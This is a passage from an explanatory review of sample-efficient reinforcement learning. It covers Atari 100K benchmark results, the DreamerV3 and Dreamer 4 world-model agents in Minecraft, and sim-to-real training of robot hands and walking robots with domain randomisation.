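The enlarged network did worse than the small one, so the gain came from how the ensemble uses its extra parameters, not how many it has. The ensemble takes more computation than BBF because each network's training target uses the outputs of all five networks, which requires 25 evaluations where BBF needs one. Its results were also uneven: it scored two and a half times as much as BBF on Up'n Down but only about half as much on Breakout and Kangaroo, and it scored lower on 11 of the 26 games.

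All three agents made two updates per step to save compute. The 0.96 is therefore comparable with the 0.84 beside it, but not with the 1.045 that BBF reached with eight updates per step. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect that the ensemble would improve with eight updates too, but they did not test this.

Other results from 2026 under the 100,000-step limit are lower. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 0.42 for its new Q-learning method and 0.54 for DreamerV3, a model-based agent covered in the next section. Chen and colleagues describe their own method's results as competitive. Most of the higher published scores come from longer runs. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 1.46 for DreamerV3, but after 10 million frames, 25 times the Atari 100K allowance. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for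 Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, matched Rainbow with a tenth of its data, but that was still 20 million frames per game.

None of these 2026 figures beats BBF's 2023 score of 1.045 in a like-for-like comparison. But EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, beat BBF on two other averages, with a mean of 2.43 compared with 2.25 and a median of 1.29 compared with 0.92.

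Small differences between papers deserve suspicion. SPR scored 0.43 in the experiments of *NASDAQ* and 0.337 in the comparison by Schwarzer and colleagues, though both were supposed to test the same algorithm. That gap is nearly as large as the ensemble's gain over BBF.

### What an average score of 1 hides

A system can fail completely on a quarter of its runs and still have an interquartile mean of 1, because the calculation discards the lowest-scoring quarter. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, the human tester scored 69,571 points and BBF scored 40.5, hardly more than random play. BBF reached 3 per cent of the human level on Seaquest and 14 per cent on Alien. The plain mean includes every run, but a few very high scores can inflate it. BBF scored almost 13 times the human level on Breakout, and four games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull) account for more than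 half of its mean of 2.25.

Sources also disagree about the human level. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the human score on Ms. Pac-Man as 6,951.6, while Kielak lists it as 15,693, and both credit DeepMind's original DQN work. BBF's 2,008 points are 26 per cent of the human level using the lower figure and 11 per cent using the higher.

The choice of games also affects results. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* argues that Kaiser and colleagues biased Atari 100K by choosing games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did well. The benchmark's 26 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge, the standard example of a game in which an agent has to explore for a long time before its first reward. Pan and Schölkopf also left such games out of their set of 47, because they usually need specialised exploration methods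 and are a poor guide to performance on other games. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing general-purpose algorithms, but it removes the games that most resemble the combination lock.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 more Atari games and made the games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. BBF scored clearly lower on the new games, but so did DQN, and on both sets BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much data. The choice of 26 games therefore makes two hours of play seem more adequate than it is, but doesn't exaggerate how much less data BBF needs than DQN.

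The two-hour limit also changes which algorithms score best. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* reran well-known algorithms at 100,000 steps and at 200 million frames. At 100,000 steps, the dueling network, a simple design from 2016, had a median score of 0.23. Three later designs that estimate the whole range of possible returns had medians between 0.05 and 0.09, although they do better than the dueling network with much more training data. Their scores at 100,000 steps are probably lower because a richer estimate needs more data to become accurate.

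Researchers had assumed that the best algorithm at 200 million frames would also be the strongest baseline at 100,000 steps, so they left the dueling network out of their comparisons. The DrQ method had a reported advantage of 82 per cent over Data-Efficient Rainbow, but its advantage over the dueling network, which its designers had built it on, was 11 per cent.

The reversal is less clear on other measures. On mean score at 100,000 steps, the dueling network (0.29) was slightly behind one of the later designs (0.31). Rankings can also persist for a while as training continues. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained for a million steps, only a fiftieth of DQN's 50 million, BBF stayed ahead of SPR and SR-SPR throughout, although SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared.

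### Games made easier

A high score may also depend on details of the game that have little to do with skill. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent and ignoring the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents for such shortcuts by making small changes to Atari games. In the changed version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the cars are stationary.

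Several kinds of agent, most of them taken ready-trained from public repositories, had played the original games for 200 million frames. They were then tested on the changed games without further training. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 games, and the others lost more. About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. On average, people did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

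The test somewhat favored people, who could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game while the agents' networks stayed fixed. IMPALA's average score across the wider set of changed games also stayed above the expert human level, so its policies still had some value. But it is hard to claim that an agent had learned to cross roads if it fails to cross one because the cars have stopped.

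In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and found similar drops in PPO agents with a wider range of changes. Neither group tested agents trained for only two hours. Shorter training might give agents less time to settle on a shortcut, or it might make them more likely to rely on shortcuts because these are quick to learn.

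With the rewritten games, PPO can now play 100 million steps, about 77 days at normal speed, in less than an hour on one graphics processor. The two-hour limit is therefore artificial for Atari itself, and Atari 100K is useful mainly as a low-cost stand-in for tasks where experience really is scarce.

### The comparison with people

BBF and the professional tester each had about two hours per game, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe the result as human-level efficiency. Many researchers think the comparison is unfair to BBF, because it started with random weights, while the tester had already spent decades learning about objects, gravity, ladders, enemies and other video games.

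An experiment by Dubey and colleagues in 2018 supports them. They removed the cues that people rely on from a simple platform game, for example by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main visual cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20, and their exploration became close to random. Removing most of these cues hardly affected the performance of a reinforcement learning agent tested on a smaller game of the same kind, since it had never used them.

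Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave an agent built-in concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals. It learned simple Atari-style games about as fast as people do. The result shows how much prior knowledge helps, but because the agent was not a deep network, the result does not show that deep reinforcement learning could acquire or use such knowledge.

The other side argues that people not only bring a lifetime of learning to a new task but also have a way of putting it to use, and that nobody has yet built a general learner that can do the same with a comparable mixture of experience. If known algorithms could spend 18 years in varied virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, car companies would presumably have taken that route. People born deaf and blind also grow up to be intelligent adults on a small fraction of the usual sensory data, which suggests that the amount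 of earlier experience is not the main reason people learn new tasks quickly.

The two hours include only real play. BBF trains on each step about 256 times, and EfficientZero searches through imagined futures before every move. On a robot, this extra computation is much easier to supply than real movement, so leaving it out is sensible. But as a measure of how close the algorithm is to human learning, the two-hour figure omits most of the work. People can rehearse too, but they can't go over each step 256 times while playing.

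In Dubey's experiment, people lost much of their speed when their knowledge stopped applying, so it is hard to blame the whole gap on the learning algorithm. The experiment does not show how well a deep network could use such knowledge. The Atari agents do not show this either, because each has seen only one game. A fairer test would give an agent broad training and then an unfamiliar game. The language models that take ARC-AGI-3, discussed later, are in roughly this position.

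## Minecraft, and practice inside a learned model

BBF matched EfficientZero on Atari without planning in a learned model, so the Atari results do not show that an agent needs such a model. Minecraft, a building and survival game, is a harder test. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. The programs DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have found diamonds after practising inside a *world model*, a network that has learned to predict what the game will do next.

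### Twelve items in the right order

Diamonds lie deep underground, and only an iron pickaxe can mine them. The player starts with nothing and first has to chop a log, cut it into planks, and make sticks and a crafting table. With those, the player can make a wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone, then use the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into ingots, and three ingots and two sticks make the iron pickaxe.

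In the usual research version of the task, the player earns one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode, ending with the diamond. This resembles the combination lock that rewards each right press, but with long stretches of unrewarded work between rewards. For example, a furnace takes eight cobblestones, and only the first one earns a point. The game also builds a new world for every episode, so an agent can't memorise a route.

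Even breaking a block is hard to learn by trial and error, because the player may have to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of holding the button at each step will hold it for 200 steps in a row only 13 per cent of the time.

### How DreamerV3 learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, which runs through a loop:

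1. The current policy plays 64 copies of the game at once, and the agent stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences.
3. Starting from stored situations, the world model and the policy generate short imagined sequences.
4. Two networks train on the imagined sequences: a *critic*, which is a value function, and an *actor*, which is the policy.

The improved actor then goes back to the real game. It picks each action directly, without searching ahead as EfficientZero does.

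The world model turns each image into a short code, z, and keeps a running memory, h, of earlier codes and actions. From h alone, it predicts the next code before the image arrives. It also uses h and z to redraw the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. In simplified form, training minimises

L = −ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(continue) + max(1, KL) + 0.1·max(1, KL)

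Each of the first three terms is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the gap between the predicted code and the code of the image that arrived. It appears twice because the full-weight term trains the prediction to match the code, while the term with a tenth of the weight trains the encoder to produce more predictable codes. The encoder could do this most easily by leaving out all the detail, so the max switches both terms off once the gap falls below 1.

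Each imagined sequence is 15 steps long, which is three quarters of a second of play. The critic has to estimate everything after that. Working backwards from the last imagined step, the agent calculates a return for each step:

R = r + γ·[(1 − λ)·v′ + λ·R′]

Here r is the predicted reward, v′ is the critic's value for the next imagined situation, and R′ is the return already calculated for that situation. With λ at 0.95, the return depends mostly on the imagined rewards and a little on the critic at every step. With γ at 0.997, rewards count for roughly the next 17 seconds.

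The critic learns to predict R. The actor's training increases

Σ (R − v)/max(1, S) · ln π(a|s) + η·H

This is the policy gradient again, with the critic's estimate v subtracted to reduce noise. S is the spread of recent returns, and dividing by it keeps the updates a similar size from task to task. The max stops the division from magnifying noise when there is hardly any reward yet. H is the randomness of the policy, and adding it with a small weight, η = 0.0003, keeps the actor exploring.

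DreamerV3 makes one update for every 32 real steps. Each update uses 1,024 stored steps, so DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 32 times. If every stored step in an update also starts a 15-step imagined sequence, the actor trains on about 480 imagined steps for each real one.

### What the first diamonds took

DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten runs within 100 million steps, which took nine days per run on a single GPU. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is 58 days of play (Hafner and colleagues give about 100 days, which does not fit the frame rate). By the end, the agent found a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes. It averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, none of which found a diamond.

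The comparison does not isolate the effect of the world model, because PPO also reuses its experience much less and runs about ten times as fast. Kielak's objection to SimPLe therefore applies here too, since a baseline with more training per step might have got further. But another test suggests that prediction matters. Hafner and colleagues blocked different learning signals on 14 other tasks and found that DreamerV3 depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and much less on rewards and values. Learning from reconstruction helps in Minecraft, where rewards are rare.

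The task was also easier than the ordinary game. The agent received its inventory as a list of numbers and could craft an item with a single command. The researchers also made blocks break faster. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, explains that a policy that picks actions at random could not learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps.

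### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed both these simplifications and the live practice. Their agent, Dreamer 4, sees only the screen and uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard. It learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid contractors to record for an earlier agent, VPT (video pretraining).

Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which come from a log of game events in the recordings. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences, and it does not play the real game until the test.

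The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. None of these agents had practised in the live game. "Imitation" is a network trained from scratch to copy the contractors. "VLA" is a vision-language-action model, here a large network pretrained on images and text and then trained to copy the contractors. "Dreamer 4 before practice" has learned the world model and how to imitate the contractors, but has not practised inside the world model.

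| Item | VPT | Imitation | VLA | Dreamer 4 before practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
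| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes is weak evidence by itself, but the effect is clear in the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe. Learning to predict video raised that rate from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent, and practice inside the learned model then raised it to 29.0 per cent. This practice made no difference to the early items, which the agent could already get by imitation.

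During the test, the agents other than VPT also received a fixed list of 25 instructions on what to work on next, such as mining three iron ores. Without the list, plain imitation made a stone pickaxe in 8.8 per cent of episodes instead of 53.8.

The agents differ greatly in the experience behind them:

| Agent | Contractors' play | Web video | Live practice | Found diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
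| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | none | no |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | 194,000 hours | yes |
| DreamerV3 | none | none | 1,400 hours | yes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | none | none | yes |

Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, but more than DreamerV3. Its 0.7 per cent is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent, because Dreamer 4 had harder controls and episodes twice as long.

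### Learning without live trials

A half-trained Minecraft agent can fall into lava without hurting anybody. Hafner and colleagues point out that on a physical robot, it is hard to keep such an agent safe, reset the scene after each attempt and supply rewards in real time. An agent that learns from recordings avoids all three problems during training.

People still have to make the recordings. The contractors' 2,541 hours amount to more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the contractors already knew how to play. For a dangerous job, people would have to do the work while being recorded. If they are careful, the recordings will contain few accidents, so a model trained on them will have little basis for predicting what leads to one. Dreamer 4's training addressed a milder version of this problem. The policy learned from successful stretches of play, but the video predictor learned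 from an unselected sample so that its predictions would not become too optimistic. Doctors' records have similar gaps, as the sepsis case shows later.

Unlabelled video might reduce the need to record players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. Its predictions kept 85 per cent of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy and all of the benefit on another. They tested only the model's predictions, and did not report how well a policy would learn inside it.

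The test also required live play. Its thousand one-hour episodes came to about two fifths as many hours as the agent learned from, and on a robot those hours would have carried a risk.

### Small errors and false rewards

In an imagined sequence, the model bases each prediction on the one before, so errors build up. Suppose it misplaces the player by 1 centimetre per step, always in the same direction. The error is 15 centimetres after 15 steps and 240 metres after the 24,000 steps of a typical diamond hunt. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total is about 4 centimetres after 15 steps and 1.5 metres after 24,000.

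The error grows much faster if the environment magnifies it, as when a robot is losing its balance. If each step enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent and adds another centimetre, the error reaches 32 centimetres after 15 steps and more than 11 metres after 50.

Training can also steer the policy towards the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that an empty furnace produces an ingot once in every thousand tries. At 20 tries a second, an actor that keeps trying gets an imagined ingot every 50 seconds on average. Even in the episodes where it succeeded, Dreamer 4 needed 12 minutes to get one legitimately. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the empty furnace, and in the real game the actor would spend the whole episode there without getting an ingot.

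DreamerV3 has two protections against this. Its imagined sequences are short and start from real situations, and its next live game would show that the furnace is empty. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction, so its training penalises the policy for straying too far from the recorded players' actions. This keeps the policy where the model has seen plenty of examples, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the players. The model also adds a little noise to its own past frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them and so reduces the build-up of errors.

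To test Dreamer 4's model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them, but only five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model that tended to add large structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of just 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory sometimes change by themselves, the kind of flaw a policy could exploit.

### When a learned model makes learning worse

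Around 1990, Richard Sutton proposed training on a mixture of real and predicted steps, a method called *Dyna*. In a maze experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, Dyna found the best policy after 62,000 steps, while Q-learning needed 531,000, though Dyna used about six times as much computing.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that this advantage can disappear when the benchmark changes. They studied MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), a popular Dyna-style method. MBPO takes SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard model-free algorithm, and fills 95 per cent of each training batch with predicted steps. It learned faster than SAC on six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. On six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, it never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned them.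 A second Dyna-style method, ALM, showed the same pattern.

Compounding errors can't explain MBPO's failure, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used imagined sequences of only one step. The model's single-step predictions were already poor on the failed tasks, where its error stayed above 25 per cent of the size of the true values and exceeded 100 per cent for a one-legged hopper. On the Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25 per cent.

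They then let MBPO use the simulator itself as its model, so every predicted step was exactly right. MBPO now made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently beat SAC. They also tried 174 combinations of settings, and none worked consistently. They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it.

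A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) had closed most of the gap themselves. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, they traced the failure to two design choices in MBPO's model. The model was trained to predict positions, speeds and rewards together without a common scale, so the small rewards barely affected its training. On a task where a humanoid figure has to stand up, it predicted rewards close to zero, and the critic learned to assign almost no value to any action. The model also predicted the change from one step to the next instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions more uncertain on these tasks.

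With both choices corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed (the later paper counts one more failure than the earlier one), and it kept its good results on Gym. Neither correction was enough alone. MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks, in one case apparently because of a touch sensor whose readings jump suddenly. The corrections also don't explain the disappointing result with the perfect model.

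In later experiments on the humanoid task, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two relatives of MBPO that measure the model's uncertainty and filter, penalise or reject doubtful predictions. Both performed at the level of a random policy until they received the same corrections. This is worrying for safety because the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was not enough to protect the policy from bad predictions.

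These results do not apply to every learned model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that DreamerV3 does very well on the Control Suite. This may be partly because its training gives rewards the same influence whatever their size.

### A robot arm and two predicted videos

Robotics teams can also train robots in simulators, where engineers write the physics by hand. A generated video world would save them that work, but it has to respond correctly to the robot's movements. Genie 3, a 2025 model that generates varied scenes, accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could then steer an imagined arm to pick things up or flip a bowl. The researchers did not train a robot policy in the model.

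Learning to predict future images can help a robot even if it never practises inside the learned model. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) added this kind of prediction to a vision-language-action model in four ways. On a simulated benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, average success rose from 71.8 per cent to between 72.9 and 76.2 per cent, depending on the method.

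Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, used predicted video for practice and then tested the result on a real UR5 robot arm. They started with Cosmos3, a network that generates both a video of the task and the actions to carry it out. After they trained it on demonstrations, about half of its videos showed the task completed. But when a separate world model, Ctrl-World, predicted what the accompanying actions would do, the task succeeded in no more than 13 per cent of cases.

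Qiao and colleagues turned this gap into a reward. For each attempt, Ctrl-World generates a video of what the proposed actions would do, and the score is

reward = −a·(difference between the two videos) − b·(difference between the last frame and a picture of the goal)

The differences are measured pixel by pixel, and a and b are weights. The policy practises without moving the robot, in batches of 128 imagined attempts split into groups of 16 that share a starting image. Training favours the actions that scored above their group's average. It changes only the part of Cosmos3 that produces actions. Both video generators stay fixed, so the policy can't raise its score by altering the pictures.

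| Task | Demonstrations | Trials | Before practice | After practice | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 40 | 50 | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Put the right toy duck in a basket | 200 | 60 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 150 | 90 | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Stack four cups | 100 | 30 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | | | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

The number of trials can be calculated from the success counts and rates for the policy before and after practice. On every task except the ducks, where there was little room to improve, the gain is too large to be luck. The lead over π0.5, a strong VLA trained on the same demonstrations, is less certain. With about 30 trials, for example, success rates of 83 and 71 per cent are hard to tell apart. Successful attempts also became quicker, and stacking the cups took a quarter fewer control steps on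 average.

The laptop experiments also showed a possible sign of the policy exploiting the model. The reward kept rising, but the success rate inside Ctrl-World peaked after about ten updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have moved into situations that Ctrl-World predicts badly, in which case its real performance might not have declined. Without trials on the real arm, it would be hard to know whether the policy had become worse, or when to stop training.

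## A robot hand and walking robots trained in simulation

In a simulator written by hand, engineers enter the shape, mass and friction of each part, and the program calculates how the parts move from the laws of mechanics. Every such simulator leaves something out, so a policy that does well in simulation usually does worse on the real machine. Roboticists call this difference the *reality gap*.

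OpenAI narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by training extensively in simulation under varied conditions. Its robot hand trained for the equivalent of 100 years with a block in 2018 and 13,000 years with a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Simulated training has since become so fast that a robot can learn to walk in 15 minutes.

### A hundred years with a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with motor-driven tendons. The policy had to turn a block on the palm to a series of target orientations. Each attempt ended when the policy dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The reward at each step was the reduction in the block's angle to the target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

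In a plain simulator, PPO learned the task from about three years of practice. On the real hand, the resulting policy completed a median of zero turns in ten trials. The team then varied the simulator's physics from episode to episode. PPO needed about 100 years of practice to reach the same standard, but the median on the real hand rose to 13 turns.

A pool of 384 machines with 6,144 processor cores generated about two years of simulated practice per hour, while one machine with eight GPUs updated the network. Training in varied simulations took about 50 hours, compared with an hour and a half without the variation.

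### Training on a range of simulators

Varying the simulator in this way is called *domain randomisation*. The computer draws the physical settings at random at the start of each episode. For the block, masses ranged from 50 to 150 per cent of their measured values, friction from 70 to 130 per cent, and the block's dimensions from 95 to 105 per cent. The team also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes, and varied the colours, lighting and camera positions in the images used to train a separate vision network.

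The training objective is the average return over all these simulators:

J(θ) = E_λ∼P [ E[ G | π_θ, λ ] ]

Here λ is the list of settings, P is the distribution they are drawn from, and G is the return of an episode run with policy π_θ under those settings. Training searches for the θ that maximizes J. The formula does not include the real hand, so the method relies on some of the simulated hands behaving enough like the real one.

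The policy never receives λ, but the physical settings stay the same for a whole episode, so its first few moves can reveal them. Similarly, someone who has used many showers with different delays learns to turn the tap a little and wait, which also works in an unfamiliar shower. The policy needs a memory to use what its earlier moves revealed. On the real hand, a network with memory reached its median of 13 turns, while two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, correctly in 80 per cent of cases.

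Walking robots often learn to adapt in two stages. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes a "teacher" policy that trains with full information about the terrain, friction and disturbances. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's own sensors, which are all it will have outside the simulator.

If the ranges are too narrow, the real machine falls outside them. Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the cost by leaving out one kind of variation at a time, with ten trials per policy on the real hand:

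| Left out of training | Median turns | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| Varied physics | 2 | 7 |
| Delays, random pushes and similar effects | 2 | 16 |
| All of these | 0 | 6 |

Ranges that are too wide increase the amount of experience needed for training. Even useful variation increased it 30-fold, from three years to 100. The policy may also settle on cautious movements that work tolerably everywhere. If most of the simulated machines are too hard to control, it may never earn enough reward to start learning, like an agent guessing at the combination lock.

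The average in the objective can also hide failures. A policy that always succeeds under 99 per cent of the settings and always fails under the rest has an average success rate of 99 per cent, but it will fail every time if the real robot resembles the settings where it fails.

### The Rubik's Cube and automatic widening

Choosing the ranges by hand took months of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice with a procedure called automatic domain randomisation:

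1. Start with a single simulator whose settings match measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one setting, fix it at one end of its current range, and draw the others at random.
3. Let the policy play, and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After enough such episodes, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

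The policy trains on simulators drawn from the current ranges, so its practice gets harder as it improves. By the end of the Rubik's Cube training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's weight from 36 to 158 grams. In simulation, the policy also learned much faster with gradually widening ranges than from scratch on fixed ranges, and wider fixed ranges made learning slower. The method is still in use, for example in *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which trains a simulated Allegro hand with it for 2 billion frames.

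A policy's score in simulation can be misleading about how well it works on a real robot. On the block task, two policies with the same network design trained for about 14 days each, one with manually chosen ranges and the other with automatic ranges that ended up at least 1.6 times as wide on average. They scored almost the same in simulation, with means of 42.5 and 40.5 turns, but on the real hand the first managed 2.7 turns and the second 13.3.

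For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software computed the solution and the network only had to move the fingers. A full scramble took 43 actions (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). The team tested scrambling instead of solving, which is equally hard for the hand and easier to set up. Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The 13,000 years include practice from before the team changed the simulator, the network and other parts of the system, so the figure is the total experience used, not the minimum the task requires.

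Each policy had ten trials on the real hand:

| Training | Source of face angles | Mean actions completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

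The best success rate, 20 per cent, comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The same policy could still turn several faces when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure how often it succeeded.

The vision network needed varied training images to judge the cube's orientation accurately in real images. Without them, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With them, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

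Even these short tests wore out the hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues call breakage one of their main difficulties. The joint that tilts the wrist broke most often, and repairs often changed how the hand behaved. A policy trained with that joint locked did better, with a median of 28.5 turns. For the cube, the team enlarged a wrist pulley, which more than tripled the life of its tendon, and fitted new tensioners, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

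When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 block policy on the modified hand, its mean fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. The network was the same, so they attributed the drop to changes in the equipment and the simulation.

### Walking after 15 minutes

OpenAI's simulators ran on thousands of ordinary processor cores. A single graphics processor can now simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. Even if each copy moved no faster than a real robot, 4,096 of them would collect 43 days of practice in 15 minutes.

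Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in roughly this way in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. Each policy took 15 minutes to train on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers. The team used fast versions of SAC and a related algorithm, which both reuse stored steps. The simulated robots walked on flat and rough ground with varied masses, friction and delays, and with a shove every few seconds. The reward had fewer than ten terms, including ones for matching the commanded speed and staying upright.

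Seo and colleagues then ran the policies on the real robots. They also used four larger GPUs to train policies that copy human movements. With these policies, a real G1 lifted a box and completed a dance of more than two minutes. These were demonstrations, so they do not show how often the robots fall.

Four-legged robots have handled harder ground. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) started with 180,000 short movements calculated for a simplified robot on flat ground, which gave 15.5 hours of motion data in eight minutes. A network learned to turn these movements into motor commands, and reinforcement learning in simulation then taught the policy when to use them and how to correct them on stairs, gaps and hurdles.

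The real robot, KAIST HOUND, covered 1.1 kilometres of a university campus and 340 metres of forest trail with fallen trees and exposed roots. It switched between trotting and bounding by itself and briefly reached 6 metres a second while jumping down a staircase. When one of its legs broke during a walk, the policy moved that leg differently and kept the robot balanced.

Learning to walk still takes a lot of experience. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts it at tens of millions of steps, or months of continuous operation on hardware. At 50 actions a second, 50 million steps would take about 12 days, so "months" is only plausible if it includes falls, repairs and resets. But simulation has lowered δ, the cost of a unit of data, so much that teams can run the extra practice that domain randomisation requires.

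Sample efficiency can still save time when data are easy to generate. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (November 2026) trained a simulated G1 to walk on rough ground in 46 seconds, excluding start-up, on four H100 GPUs. Their policy trains mostly in a learned model of the robot's movements, and it needed an eighth of the simulator steps that Seo and colleagues' version of SAC used. On a single H100, training took two and a half minutes, while the older method took about nine and a half. They have not yet tried the policy on a real robot.

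### What simulators get wrong

A walking robot is well suited to simulation. Its body is made mostly of rigid parts whose sizes and weights engineers can measure. It touches the world mainly with its feet, and it gets a useful reward at almost every step. The simulated ground can also be fairly gentle. The "rough terrain" in Bohlinger and Peters's test varies in height by only a few centimetres.

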